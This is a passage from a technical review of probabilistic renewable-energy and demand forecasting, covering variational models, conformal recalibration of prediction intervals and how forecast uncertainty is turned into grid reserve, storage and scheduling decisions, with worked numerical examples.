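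That interval score can't be right if it uses the same units as the other errors. Whenever an interval contains the point forecast, its score is at least as large as the point forecast's absolute error. The average absolute error was 0.0387 kWh, more than twice the reported interval score. Kaur and colleagues changed the divergence because the old one gave too little variance, yet the new intervals were narrower. They treat this as an improvement, but without coverage figures, the intervals could equally be overconfident.

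Li and colleagues' model is closer to a VRNN because it draws a latent variable rather than random weights. They forecast three steps ahead on five datasets, including solar output and household demand in Houston. Their model's CRPS was 52% lower than that of the best competing model for solar output and 87% lower for household demand.

Li and colleagues used weather and calendar data to adjust the network itself, while the competing models took them as ordinary inputs. The comparison therefore does not show how much the latent variable contributed. Li and colleagues describe their forecasts as better calibrated and see the small variance as an advantage, but they report no coverage or interval widths. A low CRPS does not establish calibration, because it can come mostly from a more accurate central forecast.

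### Wind power and rival methods

Wen, Pinson and colleagues (2024) compared methods for wind more carefully in *Tackling Missing Values in Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting*. They used seven years of hourly US data and forecast one to three hours ahead from past power. Because sensors often fail, they deleted 20% of the readings at random to test how well each method handled missing data. Their own model is a variational autoencoder without a recurrent part. It treats both missing readings and future power as unknown values and infers them from the remaining readings.

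| Method | CRPS, 1 hour ahead (% of capacity) | 2 hours ahead | 3 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run distribution | 18.6 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| DeepAR, a recurrent network | 7.8 | 10.2 | 12.1 |
| Quantile regression, gaps filled first | 7.8 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| Variational autoencoder | 7.3 | 9.7 | 11.5 |
| Separate model for each variable | 6.9 | 9.1 | 10.9 |
| Quantile regression, complete data | 6.9 | 9.3 | 11.2 |

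The variational model beat DeepAR and quantile regression when readings were missing. The method that fits a separate model for each variable did slightly better, but it took 41 minutes to train, compared with 7 for the variational model. With 5% of readings missing, the variational model's one-hour score was 6.9, the same as quantile regression on complete data. Its advantage seems to come from handling gaps, and there is no sign that it would beat quantile regression on a complete record.

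This study checked calibration, unlike most of the solar studies. The variational model's reliability diagram was close to that of quantile regression on complete data. Its intervals were narrower than those of the method with separate models, though that method had the better CRPS. Wen and colleagues show coverage and widths as graphs, so exact figures can't be compared.

They also tested how much the training objective matters. The ordinary evidence lower bound uses one latent draw inside the logarithm. Averaging over K draws before taking the logarithm gives a tighter bound:

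log [ (1/K) Σₖ p(x, zₖ) / q(zₖ | x) ]

The CRPS one hour ahead was 7.8 with one draw, no better than quantile regression with filled gaps, and 7.3 with 50 draws. Replacing the flexible encoder with a normal one raised it to 7.5. At forecast time, the method also gave more weight to latent draws that fit the available readings well, which partly corrects for errors in the encoder. A standard VRNN has none of these refinements, so these results may not apply to it.

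Ensembles and dropout, two other common ways to estimate uncertainty, both gave intervals that were too wide in Chen and Yu's turbine tests with all the training data. Bayes by Backprop came closest to the stated coverage. This is the best evidence here for random weights, although the tests did not involve day-ahead forecasts.

Diffusion models, a newer alternative, generate plausible outcomes by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. *Quantile Regression, Variational Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models for Uncertainty Quantification* compares the three methods in its title on forecasts of wind speed several weeks ahead. All three gave more realistic patterns across a region than adding independent noise at each location. They differed in spread, accuracy and physical realism, and none was best on every measure.

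The variational model in that comparison was trained to minimise squared error, so its decoder did not learn a standard deviation, and all the spread in its forecasts came from the latent draws and the weather ensemble. As in the earlier wind-farm example, this can make intervals too narrow, so a version with a learned standard deviation might rank differently. The models also forecast wind speed rather than power, at lead times more useful for scheduling turbine maintenance than for buying the next day's reserve.

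## Can miscalibrated intervals be corrected after training?

Engineers can often correct a model's average coverage without retraining it, by comparing its past forecasts with what happened. The corrections need only this record, so they work for a VRNN, quantile regression or a forecast from an outside company. One family of corrections remaps the model's quantiles, for example by using its 2% quantile as the 5% quantile. The other, conformal prediction, widens or narrows intervals according to the model's recent misses. Neither adds information about tomorrow's weather.

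### Remapping the quantiles

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018) describe the remapping method in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*. For each stated probability p, the engineer counts how many past outcomes were below the model's p quantile:

R(p) = (number of past outcomes below the model's p quantile) / (number of past outcomes)

A reliability diagram plots R(p), the fraction of outcomes that fall below the model's p-quantile, against p. Kuleshov and colleagues smooth R by fitting a curve that never decreases. To forecast a 5% quantile, the engineer finds the p for which R(p) is 5% and uses the model's quantile at that p.

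For the group of wind farms whose model gives a standard deviation of 40 MW when the true value is 50 MW, output falls below the model's 5% quantile 9.4% of the time and below its 2% quantile 5% of the time. The corrected 5% quantile is therefore the model's 2% quantile, or the 20th lowest of 1,000 scenarios instead of the 50th. The corrected 1% quantile would be about the second lowest. That scenario's value depends heavily on chance, so correcting the far tail takes many more scenarios.

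The past outcomes should come from data that the model did not train on. Zelikman and colleagues trained their solar models on 2016 data, fitted the corrections on 2017 data and tested on 2018 data. Kuleshov and colleagues fitted their corrections on the training data and saw no significant overfitting. Reusing the training data would probably have failed for Chen and Yu's overtrained wind networks, whose training errors were much smaller than their errors on new data.

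### Adjusting intervals by past misses

Conformal prediction measures misses in megawatts. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, start with a model's lower and upper limits, l and u, and give each past outcome x a score:

score = max( l − x, x − u )

The score is positive if the outcome missed the interval and negative if it fell inside. For an interval with stated coverage 1 − α, the corrected limits are

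[ l − Q, u + Q ]

where Q is the k-th smallest of the n past scores, and k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Suppose a 12 MW wind farm has 80% intervals for ten past evenings. On one evening the interval was 6 to 11 MW and output was 4.5 MW, which gives a score of 1.5. On another the interval was 3 to 8 MW and output was 5 MW, which gives −2. In order, the ten scores are

−3, −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2.5

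Five of the ten scores are positive, so the intervals covered only half of the outcomes. k is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9, so Q is the ninth smallest score, 1.5. If the model's interval for tomorrow is 4 to 9 MW, the corrected one is 2.5 to 10.5 MW. If the past intervals had been too wide, Q would have been negative and the interval would have shrunk.

Adjusting both limits by the same amount can widen the interval on the wrong side. Suppose the two smallest misses, 0.2 and 0.5 MW, were above the interval and the other three were below it. Romano and colleagues also give a version that corrects each limit separately. If 10% of outcomes may fall outside the interval on each side, this version lowers the lower limit by 2.5 MW and raises the upper one by 0.5 MW, giving 1.5 to 9.5 MW. This interval is as wide as the one from the equal adjustment, but its lower limit suits an operator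 buying upward reserve better.

Ten scores are too few for a 95% interval, because k would be 11, more than the number available. A 99% interval needs at least 99 past scores, and with exactly 99 its width depends on the largest one.

The method adds the same number of megawatts to a narrow interval as to a wide one, so any difference in width between calm and stormy evenings has to come from the model. Romano and colleagues show the benefit of varying the width on simulated data with uneven noise. A conformal method built around a point forecast gave intervals with a fixed width of 2.91, while theirs averaged 1.99, and both covered about 91% of outcomes. Gangwar, Bains and Brahma (2026), in *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting*, instead divide each miss by the spread of an ensemble of models, so the correction is larger when the models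 disagree more.

### Why weather breaks the guarantee

Conformal prediction provably achieves at least the stated coverage, however poor the model is, provided the observations are exchangeable. This means that the past and new observations would be equally probable in any order. In the example, tomorrow's score would then be equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 11, so the probability that it is no higher than the ninth smallest past score would be 9/11, or 82%.

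Weather-driven forecast errors are not exchangeable. A front that arrives late causes several misses in a row, and errors in a stormy January differ from those in a calm July. An upgrade to the weather model or the turbines also makes old scores less relevant. Quantile remapping has the same weakness, because the method of Kuleshov and colleagues assumes independent data from an unchanging source.

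A common response is to use only the most recent scores. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) applies this to an LSTM's forecasts of British power prices and warns that rolling calibration only partly solves the problem. A short window also contains few misses. A correct 99% limit should have only about ten in 1,000 half-hours, or about three weeks.

Calibration errors also vary with lead time. *Feature Fitted Online Conformal Prediction for Deep Time Series Forecasting Model* (2025) reports a solar model whose intervals covered 88.5% of outcomes overall but only 72% at the worst time step. A single correction for all time steps would leave most of that gap. *FETS Benchmark* (2026) describes correcting energy forecasts separately for each quantile and each range of lead times.

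### Adapting to misses as they happen

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the miss rate that the method aims for after every outcome. If α is the intended miss rate and a(t) is the rate used at time t, then

a(t+1) = a(t) + γ·( α − miss(t) )

where miss(t) is 1 if the outcome was outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A lower a(t) gives a wider interval. With α at 10% and γ at 0.005, each miss lowers the rate by 0.45 percentage points and each success raises it by 0.05, so nine successes cancel one miss.

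Gibbs and Candès prove a limit on the long-run error that needs no assumption about the data. Over T forecasts, starting from a(1) = 10%, the average miss rate differs from 10% by at most

(0.9 + γ) / (γT)

For a year of hourly forecasts with γ at 0.005, that is about 2 percentage points. The guarantee applies only to the average over the whole period, so the intervals could still be too narrow in every storm.

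A larger γ makes the method respond faster but also makes the interval widths unstable. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row take a(t) from 10% to below zero, and the interval becomes unlimited, which for a wind farm means zero to full capacity. In day-ahead forecasting, the outcome arrives a day late, so the weather that caused a miss may have passed before the method can adjust.

### Separate corrections for different conditions

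Another approach corrects tomorrow's interval using only past forecasts made in similar conditions. The simplest version, called Mondrian conformal prediction, sorts past scores into groups, such as low, medium and high forecast wind, and calculates Q within each group. The operator has to know the group when the forecast is made, so groups can be based on forecast wind but not on measured wind.

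Calculating a separate correction for each group of forecasts addresses conditional coverage more directly than a single correction does, but each group has fewer scores. Gangwar and colleagues group irradiance forecasts by hour of day and wind speed forecasts by the spread of their ensemble. If a group has fewer than 30 scores, they calculate its correction from all the scores instead. Even 30 scores are few for a 90% interval with 5% in each tail, because the correction on each side is the largest of the 30.

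The groups can also be gradual. Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction*, give each past score a weight that depends on how closely its conditions match those of the new forecast. They describe conditions by recent output, time of day and year, position between sunrise and sunset, and the weather forecast. One of their weightings is

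weight = exp( −γ × squared distance between the two sets of conditions )

where γ now sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Q is then a weighted quantile of the scores. Moradi and colleagues also try clusters of similar hours and a fixed number of nearest matches.

### Day-ahead solar forecasts in the United States

Moradi and colleagues tested these corrections on 2019 solar forecasts from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. The data cover 1,149 sites in three grid regions and each region's total solar output. The first two months provided the initial scores, and the corrections then updated daily. The results cover only daylight hours, so the easy prediction of zero output at night doesn't inflate them.

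The table shows the 90% intervals for ERCOT, the Texas grid. In the rows for similar conditions, the system intervals use the gradual weighting and the site intervals use clusters.

| ERCOT forecast | Coverage (%) | Average width (% of capacity) | Interval score (% of capacity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System, original | 77.5 | 19.3 | 34.6 |
| System, one correction | 89.1 | 22.6 | 32.4 |
| System, similar conditions | 90.1 | 21.7 | 27.4 |
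| Sites, original | 47.9 | 20.7 | 133.0 |
| Sites, one correction | 90.1 | 48.0 | 71.0 |
| Sites, similar conditions | 90.1 | 47.0 | 68.8 |

For the whole system, coverage rose by about 13 percentage points and the intervals became 12% wider. At the sites, coverage rose by 42 points, but the intervals more than doubled in width. These 90% intervals span nearly half of a site's capacity, so they are of limited use even if they are calibrated. The single correction also reached 90.1% coverage at the sites, and matching conditions narrowed the intervals there by only about 2%.

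Moradi and colleagues' claim that their method improved system-level coverage "while reducing or maintaining interval width" is true of MISO and SPP but not of ERCOT. In MISO, which covers much of the central United States, coverage rose from 82.1% to 91.9% while average width fell from 12.6% to 9.0% of capacity. In SPP, on the Great Plains, coverage rose from 80.9% to 90.7% and width fell from 13.9% to 10.3%.

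Correction can make intervals narrower overall and still cover more outcomes if the original intervals were too wide in some hours and too narrow in others. In SPP, the method widened the intervals in the early morning and evening and often narrowed them around midday, while a single correction widened them by nearly the same amount all day. Moradi and colleagues had no weather forecasts for ERCOT, which may be why matching conditions helped less there.

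The adaptive method of Gibbs and Candès did worst, with 72.8% coverage at the ERCOT sites. Its step sizes were probably too small to correct such a poor starting point. Even at 0.001, the largest step size Moradi and colleagues tried, the theoretical limit on coverage error over about 3,700 daylight hours is about 24 percentage points.

### Two British wind farms

Somers tested corrections on wind power at Kelmarsh in 2024 and at Penmanshiel, a 14-turbine farm in southern Scotland, in 2023. The six forecasting models range from simple persistence to TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for tables of data, and none is a variational recurrent network. Each model made forecasts 30 minutes, 3 hours and 24 hours ahead, with the weather data delayed as it would be for a real user.

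A single correction based on up to 1,000 recent scores brought average coverage close to 90% for both farms and all three horizons. At 24 hours, quantile regression with decision trees had covered only 83% of outcomes at Kelmarsh and 78% at Penmanshiel. Raising both figures to 90% made the intervals roughly a tenth wider. ARIMA, a standard time-series model, had produced intervals that were too wide, and the correction narrowed them. The interval score stayed the same or improved in 30 of 36 comparisons and worsened by less than 0.3% in the other six.

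The averages hid large differences between calm and windy periods. The next table gives the coverage of day-ahead 90% intervals when forecast wind was at least 11 m/s, with Kelmarsh first and Penmanshiel second.

| Forecaster | Original (%) | One correction (%) | Correction by forecast wind (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 45 / 65 | 53 / 65 | 88 / 88 |
| Models trained on resampled data | 73 / 63 | 87 / 79 | 89 / 91 |
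| Quantile regression | 81 / 77 | 89 / 86 | 88 / 90 |
| TabPFN | 89 / 92 | 89 / 90 | 88 / 90 |

With a single correction for all wind levels, ARIMA covered 96–97% of outcomes in light winds, which offset its poor coverage in strong winds. Separate corrections for light, average and high forecast wind removed most of this imbalance, and the intervals were 2–4% narrower overall. TabPFN hardly needed correcting. All of these methods help less when a model already uses the weather forecast well.

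Adaptive methods helped only at short forecast horizons. Even when Somers chose the best adaptive method in hindsight for each case, the interval score was 3.5% better than with the single correction at 30 minutes, 1.2% better at 3 hours and 1.0% worse at 24 hours. Step size mattered a great deal. For quantile regression at Kelmarsh, a step of 0.05 kept day-ahead coverage at 90%, but the intervals had an average width of 71% of capacity, compared with 41% for the single correction.

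### When the weather forecast is wrong

Somers also grouped the day-ahead results by actual wind speed, estimated from a reconstruction of past weather. In 16% of high-wind periods, the weather forecast had predicted average wind (5 to 11 m/s). Coverage in those periods was only about 55%, whether the intervals were uncorrected, had a single correction, or had a separate correction for each wind class.

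Correcting intervals separately for each class of forecast wind cannot fix these cases, because the method groups them with average-wind forecasts. Suppose 5% of average-wind forecasts turn out to be high-wind periods, and 45% of outcomes in those periods fall outside the interval. These periods add only 2.25 percentage points to the class's miss rate, so the class can still reach 90% coverage if 8.2% of the other outcomes fall outside their intervals.

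The 55% figure is a useful measure of how exposed the user is to weather forecast errors, but like coverage during ramps, it is not a fair test of calibration, because the periods are chosen by an outcome that nobody knew in advance. Covering those periods without knowing which they are would mean widening all the average-wind intervals, including the many that are already wide enough.

Somers measures the size of the misses as energy outside the interval. Across all periods of high actual wind, correcting by forecast wind instead of using the single correction cut this energy by more than 40% at both sites, from 0.23 to 0.13 MWh per forecast at Kelmarsh and from 0.50 to 0.29 MWh at Penmanshiel. Most of the reduction probably came from periods that the weather forecast had classified correctly, because coverage did not improve in those it had misclassified.

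At least 90% of the missed energy was above the upper limit, meaning the farms produced more than expected. For a system operator, this is mainly a problem for downward reserve. Somers points out that a smaller shortfall can cost more when supply is tight. The tests exclude curtailed periods, which are most common in high winds, so the intervals describe available power rather than the output a farm would deliver.

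Better weather forecasts would address the cause. Somers also suggests replacing fixed wind classes with probabilities for each class. At present, a forecast of 10.9 m/s gets the same correction as one of 6 m/s, even though high winds are much more likely with the first forecast.

### Retraining, and tests on variational recurrent networks

"Recalibration" can also mean retraining, as in *Recalibration of Recurrent Neural Networks for Short-Term Wind Power Forecasting* (Toubeau, Dapoz and colleagues, 2021). They used an LSTM to make day-ahead point forecasts of Belgian onshore wind. When they updated its weights every seven days using the previous 30 days of data, its root-mean-square error over 2017 fell from 115 to about 102 MW, compared with 111 MW for the Belgian operator's own forecast.

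Toubeau and colleagues chose the seven-day schedule and 30-day window using results from the same test year, so the gain may be slightly overstated. The largest errors also remained a problem after retraining, as the upward reserve calculated from the forecast errors rose from 265 to 292 MW, although the downward requirement fell from 319 to 255 MW. Retraining can improve the central forecast, but the intervals still need to be checked separately.

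No published study appears to have tested either family of corrections on a VRNN's power forecasts. The closest test is by Kuleshov and colleagues, who forecast daily sales of one grocery product at four shops using a recurrent network with dropout as a form of variational inference. The network's 90% intervals missed most outcomes before remapping and contained about 90% of them afterwards.

Zelikman and colleagues corrected a non-recurrent dropout network that forecasts solar irradiance. Remapping lowered its CRPS, averaged over seven stations, from 49.9 to 45.2 watts per square metre (9%). They also list an ordinary network that outputs a normal distribution, which they call a "variational neural network".

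A VRNN's intervals for a single hour should be easy to correct, because sorting its scenarios gives the quantiles that both methods need. If the decoder's standard deviation is too small, or the spread grows too slowly with lead time, a separate correction for each lead time should restore average coverage. These corrections can do little about errors caused by ice on turbine blades if the record contains hardly any icy days.

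Correcting each hour's interval does not correct the scenarios. An engineer can replace each scenario's hourly values with the corrected quantiles of the same rank, so a weather front that arrives early in a scenario still arrives early. However, if the model underestimates how long errors persist, the distribution of the total shortfall over four hours will still be too narrow. For a battery or a slow plant, it is safer to correct the quantiles of that total directly, using observed totals.

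## How is a probabilistic forecast turned into a quantity of reserve?

An extra megawatt of reserve is worth buying if the shortage cost it is expected to save exceeds its price. Suppose a megawatt of reserve costs $10 for an hour, and a megawatt-hour of shortage costs $400 more than the same energy from reserve. The operator pays the $10 in any case but saves the $400 only if it needs that megawatt, so the purchase breaks even when the chance of needing it is 10/400, or 2.5%.

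In general, let D be the extra supply the system will need beyond its schedule, R the reserve, c_R the price of reserve and c_S the cost of shortage. The expected cost is

C(R) = c_R · R + c_S · E[ max( D − R, 0 ) ]

One more megawatt adds c_R and saves c_S multiplied by the chance that D exceeds R. Cost is lowest where these are equal:

P( D > R ) = c_R / c_S

The operator should therefore hold reserve equal to the 1 − c_R/c_S quantile of D, which is the 97.5% quantile here. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing the demand. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (Yao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule to size reserve for a computing cluster's demand.

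If wind is the only uncertainty, the upward reserve is the gap between scheduled output and the 2.5% quantile of wind power. With 1,000 scenarios from a VRNN, that quantile is roughly the 25th lowest value. Downward reserve uses the upper end of the distribution and has its own cost ratio. If a surplus costs only $100 per megawatt-hour, the accepted chance of having too little downward reserve is 10%.

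Few operators know what a shortage costs, but an operator that directly chooses what chance of shortage to accept implicitly sets a value for that cost. For example, accepting a 0.1% chance when reserve costs $10 per megawatt-hour implies that a shortage costs $10,000 per megawatt-hour.

### What a wrong spread costs

Suppose wind forecast errors are normal with a mean of zero and a true standard deviation of 100 MW. The 97.5% quantile is 1.96 standard deviations above zero, so the operator needs 196 MW of reserve to cover 97.5% of errors. The table shows what happens if the model gives a different standard deviation and the operator trusts it.

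| Standard deviation from the model (MW) | Reserve held (MW) | Actual chance of shortfall | Hours of shortfall a year | Expected cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 137 | 8.5% | 745 | $2,932 |
| 100 | 196 | 2.5% | 219 | $2,338 |
| 130 | 255 | 0.5% | 47 | $2,617 |

With the overconfident model, the operator spends $588 an hour less on reserve, but expected shortage costs rise by $1,182 an hour, for a net loss of about $5.2 million a year. In this example, overstating the spread by the same 30 MW costs less than half as much, about $2.4 million a year, nearly all of it spent on reserve that sits idle.

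Miscalibration does more damage when shortages are expensive. If a shortage costs $4,000 per megawatt-hour, the accepted chance of a shortfall is 0.25% and the right reserve is 281 MW. An operator who relies on the model with the 70 MW spread holds 196 MW and has shortfalls ten times as often as intended.

The rule depends on a single tail quantile, which is harder to estimate and check than the middle of the distribution. In *Wind Energy* (2013), Pinson warns that models estimated without an assumed distribution shape may have too few relevant observations for quantiles below 5% or above 95%. Reserve decisions usually need those quantiles.

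### Combining wind, solar, demand and outages

Wind is only part of D. If each error is the actual value minus the forecast, then

D = demand error − wind error − solar error + lost generation

When the errors are independent, an engineer can combine their distributions by convolution, which adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that give each total. The engineer can also combine them by sampling, which means drawing one value from each distribution, calculating D, repeating this thousands of times and sorting the results.

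Take standard deviations of 100 MW for wind, 60 MW for solar and 80 MW for demand. Separate reserves at the 97.5% level would be 196, 118 and 157 MW, or 470 MW altogether once rounding is removed. The right total depends on how the errors move together:

| Relationship between the errors | Standard deviation of D (MW) | Reserve needed (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| All reach their worst values together | 240 | 470 |
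| Independent | 141 | 277 |
| Unexpected cloud cuts both solar output and air conditioning (correlation 0.5) | 123 | 242 |
| Demand tends to be high when wind is low (correlation −0.5) | 167 | 328 |

Adding the separate reserves gives the correct total only in the first row. Assuming independence can give too much reserve or too little. If the last row applies, a reserve of 277 MW leaves the operator short in about 4.9% of hours, twice the intended share. Joint scenarios of demand, wind and solar avoid this problem if the model has learned how the three are related.

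Costilla-Enriquez, Ortega-Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves*, checked whether forecast errors were correlated before using convolution. In a dataset modelled on New York's grid, the correlations between demand, wind and solar errors within a zone were no larger than 0.09 in magnitude, which supports using convolution for those data. But the data are synthetic, so the low correlations may partly reflect how the data were generated. The check also leaves out correlations between neighbouring zones, where one weather front can cause errors in several wind forecasts.

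Plant failures do not follow a normal distribution. Suppose a 400 MW plant has a 1% chance of being unavailable, independent of the other errors. If the accepted chance of a shortfall is 2.5%, including the possible outage raises the reserve from 277 to 298 MW. If the accepted chance is 0.5%, the reserve rises from 364 to 436 MW because failures then account for most of the remaining risk. A fixed allowance for outages would therefore not suit both targets.

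Combining sources also reduces the effect of an error in any one of them. If the wind model gives a standard deviation of 70 MW instead of 100 MW and the other independent forecasts are right, the operator holds 239 MW and the chance of shortfall is 4.5%, compared with 8.5% in the wind-only case. The forecast of D is therefore the one whose calibration matters. Pinson makes the related point in *Wind Energy* that the best reserve is a quantile of the whole system's margin, which is hard to trace back to any particular quantile of wind power.

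### Limiting the size of shortfalls

Limiting how often shortfalls happen does not limit how large they are. In the wind-only example, shortfalls average 38 MW with 196 MW of reserve. Adding a 1% chance of losing a 1,000 MW plant raises the 97.5% quantile only to 217 MW, but it raises the expected shortage from 0.9 to about 8 MWh per hour.

If every missing megawatt-hour costs $400, 217 MW is still the cheapest choice. In practice, large shortages probably cost more per megawatt-hour, because the operator uses up its cheaper remedies first. Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues therefore add a limit on the expected uncovered amount. For reserve equal to the α quantile, q, it is

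Δ = (1 − α) · ( average of D when D exceeds q − q )

The average in the brackets is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which banks also use to measure large losses. The operator chooses a ceiling for Δ and buys enough reserve to stay below it. Because CVaR depends on the whole tail beyond the quantile, a forecast with the right 97.5% quantile can still understate the risk if the rest of its tail is too thin. When Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues replaced the observed error distributions with normal ones, the calculated risk was too low in most New York zones, often by a wide margin.

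They also compared reserves for the most uncertain day in the dataset, using either past errors or that day's probabilistic forecasts. Using the forecasts resulted in less upward reserve and, after about eight hours, more downward reserve. The comparison does not show that these amounts were safer, because the risk on that day was measured with the same probabilistic forecasts.

### Chance constraints

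So far, reserve has been one number for the whole system. An operator also has to decide which plants provide it and whether the wires can carry the result. A chance-constrained schedule is the cheapest plan that satisfies

P( all limits hold ) ≥ 1 − ε

where the limits cover total supply, each plant's output and the flow on each line, and ε is the accepted chance of breaking any of them. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part II)*, describe a common version in which each plant corrects a fixed share of the total wind error. If wind falls 100 MW short, a plant with a 30% share produces 30 MW more. The wind error thus determines how much reserve each plant needs and how the flow on each line will change.

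Reserve decisions depend on how forecast errors are correlated across sites. Suppose two wind farms export over a 500 MW line, with the balancing plants at the far end, and each farm's error has a standard deviation of 50 MW. To keep the chance of overload at 2.5%, the operator has to leave 139 MW of the line free if the errors are independent, but 196 MW if they always move together. If they move together but the model treats them as independent, the line overloads in about 8% of hours. Checking each farm's intervals separately would not detect this fault, because they can be perfectly calibrated even when the model gets the correlation wrong. A VRNN could have this fault if its latent variable has collapsed and was the model's only link between the farms.

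The reserve also depends on whether the risk limit applies to each hour or to the whole day. As with whole-day coverage, the daily risk depends on how misses cluster. A 2.5% chance of a shortage in each hour gives a 46% chance of at least one shortage that day if the hours are independent, but only 2.5% if all 24 hours always fall short together. The usual shortcut is to divide the daily limit by 24. With a daily limit of 2.5%, each hour gets about 0.1%, and the reserve in the 100 MW example rises to 308 MW. This keeps the daily risk within the limit however the hours are related, but Geng and Xie note that it can be very conservative when there are many limits.

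Engineers often also assume that forecast errors are normally distributed, because each constraint then becomes a margin of a set number of standard deviations. Geng and Xie say this assumption is often doubtful and cite evidence that wind forecast errors have much heavier tails than a normal distribution.

### Scheduling against scenarios

A scenario-based schedule carries the forecast paths directly into the choice of plants. Roald, Pozo and colleagues, in *Power Systems Optimization under Uncertainty*, split such problems into two stages. In the first, the operator makes the decisions that cannot wait, such as which plants to start and how much reserve to buy. In the second, the uncertainty resolves and the operator balances the system with what it has. With S equally likely scenarios, the aim is to minimise

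cost(x) + (1/S) · Σₛ Q(x, s)

where x stands for the early decisions and Q(x, s) is the cost of balancing in scenario s after making them. Programs calculate Q by dispatching the available plants along each path, within the limits on how fast they can change output.

When an optimisation schedules plants against a set of forecast scenarios, a separate reserve rule isn't strictly necessary. The optimisation starts an extra plant if doing so avoids enough shortage across the scenarios, and that plant's spare capacity is the reserve. *Evaluating Stochastic Methods in Power System Operations with Wind Power* (2016) found that scenario-based schedules performed best with no extra wind reserve. It also tested a simpler method, which held reserve equal to the gap between the 50% and 10% quantiles of forecast wind power. Using a quantile below 10% increased reserve costs by more than the benefit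 it provided.

Some decisions can be made without a full set of paths. Beykirch, Janke and Steinke (2022), in *Bidding and Scheduling in Energy Markets*, worked out the simplest sufficient forecast for a company that schedules its own plant and buys or sells the difference. If the plant has no start-up cost and the company has no storage, a separate distribution of net load for each hour is enough. If there are start-up costs, the company needs the joint distribution of neighbouring hours, because whether the plant has to start depends on its state an hour earlier. A company with storage needs the joint distribution of all hours. These results should broadly apply to a system operator, although the analysis leaves out the grid's limits.

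Scenario-based schedules are worse when the scenarios misrepresent how wind changes from hour to hour, even if the calibration histogram for every hour is flat. Suppose a model scatters low-wind hours at random among its scenarios, when real ones come in runs. Starting a slow plant would then look wasteful, because no single scenario contains enough consecutive low-wind hours to justify it.

A set of 50 scenarios has a 28% chance of containing none of the worst 2.5% of outcomes, so the schedule may not account for the events that the reserve is meant to cover. Using more scenarios reduces this risk but slows the optimisation.

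### Scheduling against a set of outcomes

Robust optimisation uses probabilities before scheduling, when the forecaster decides how large the uncertainty set should be. The operator defines this set as the range of outcomes that the plan has to withstand, then finds the cheapest plan that works for every outcome in it, without considering how likely each one is.

The simplest set is a box made of separate intervals, one for each wind farm, which allows every farm to be at its lower limit at once. In the earlier example, each of the ten farms has an error with a standard deviation of 10 MW, and the correlation between any two errors is 0.5. A box with limits at 1.96 standard deviations requires 196 MW of upward reserve, while the 97.5% quantile of the farms' total shortfall is only 145 MW. Stratigakos, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system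 operations*, learn sets whose shape follows the links between farms and changes with the weather. If the model gets those links wrong, the set includes unlikely combinations of errors and leaves out likely ones.

Planners usually choose the set's size by coverage, so for 95% reliability they make it large enough to contain 95% of outcomes. This is sufficient but often more than necessary, because a plan can also cope with many outcomes outside the set. For example, if a system has one wind farm and needs only upward reserve, unexpectedly high wind does no harm, so a 95% interval of ±196 MW fails only 2.5% of the time. An interval of ±164 MW would give the intended 95% reliability.

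Stratigakos and colleagues therefore test sets of different sizes on held-out data, count how often the resulting schedules break a limit, and choose the size from those counts. Violations do not always fall as the set grows, because a larger set can produce a different schedule that breaks a limit under an outcome the old one kept within limits, so they have to correct for this. In their tests, calibrating on violations generally came closer to the reliability target, at lower cost, than calibrating on coverage.

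Their schedules also include a check that reserve can be delivered. A plant with 200 MW to spare cannot help a region if the transmission line into that region is full. This is a reason to model each location separately even when the forecast of the system total is well calibrated.

### Why hourly intervals cannot size storage or ramping

A battery or pumped-storage plant has to cover the running sum of the forecast errors, which prediction intervals for each hour do not determine. *Storage Scheduling with Stochastic Uncertainties* (2018) explains that this sum is hard to calculate because errors at different times are correlated. The ramping capability needed, or how fast plants must be able to change output, depends on the difference between one hour's error and the next.

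The table gives the 97.5% requirement for each purpose when every hour's error has a standard deviation of 100 MW. The hourly intervals are the same in both rows. In the second row, the correlation between errors is 0.9 for neighbouring hours, 0.81 for hours two apart and 0.73 for hours three apart.

| Correlation between neighbouring hours | Reserve for one hour (MW) | Energy over four hours (MWh) | Rise in need from one hour to the next (MW) |
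|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 196 | 392 | 277 |
| 0.9 | 196 | 736 | 88 |

If the second row is true but an engineer assumes the first, the battery will be little more than half the size it should be and will run out in about 15% of four-hour periods. An operator who makes the same assumption will buy three times the ramping capability needed to cover forecast errors. Changes in net load that the forecast predicts require additional ramping capability.

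*Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (Nikseresht, 2026) reports that schedules based on demand forecasts broke the storage energy limit on 36.7% of days in New England and 57.5% in the Mid-Atlantic states when they ignored correlations between the hourly forecast errors. Using the joint distribution of the 24 hourly errors cut these figures to 4.1% and 8.5%. The tests used actual temperatures instead of temperature forecasts, so real day-ahead errors would probably be larger.

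Nikseresht also proves that, when errors have long memory, the energy required over n hours grows as n to the power H, with H above 0.5. For independent errors the power is 0.5, so a period four times as long needs twice the energy. If H were 0.9, it would need about 3.5 times as much. *Sizing Co-located Storage for Uncertain Renewable Energy Sold Through Forward Contracts* (2022) cites a similar finding that wind models that capture correlation over time poorly can understate the necessary storage by as much as 50%.

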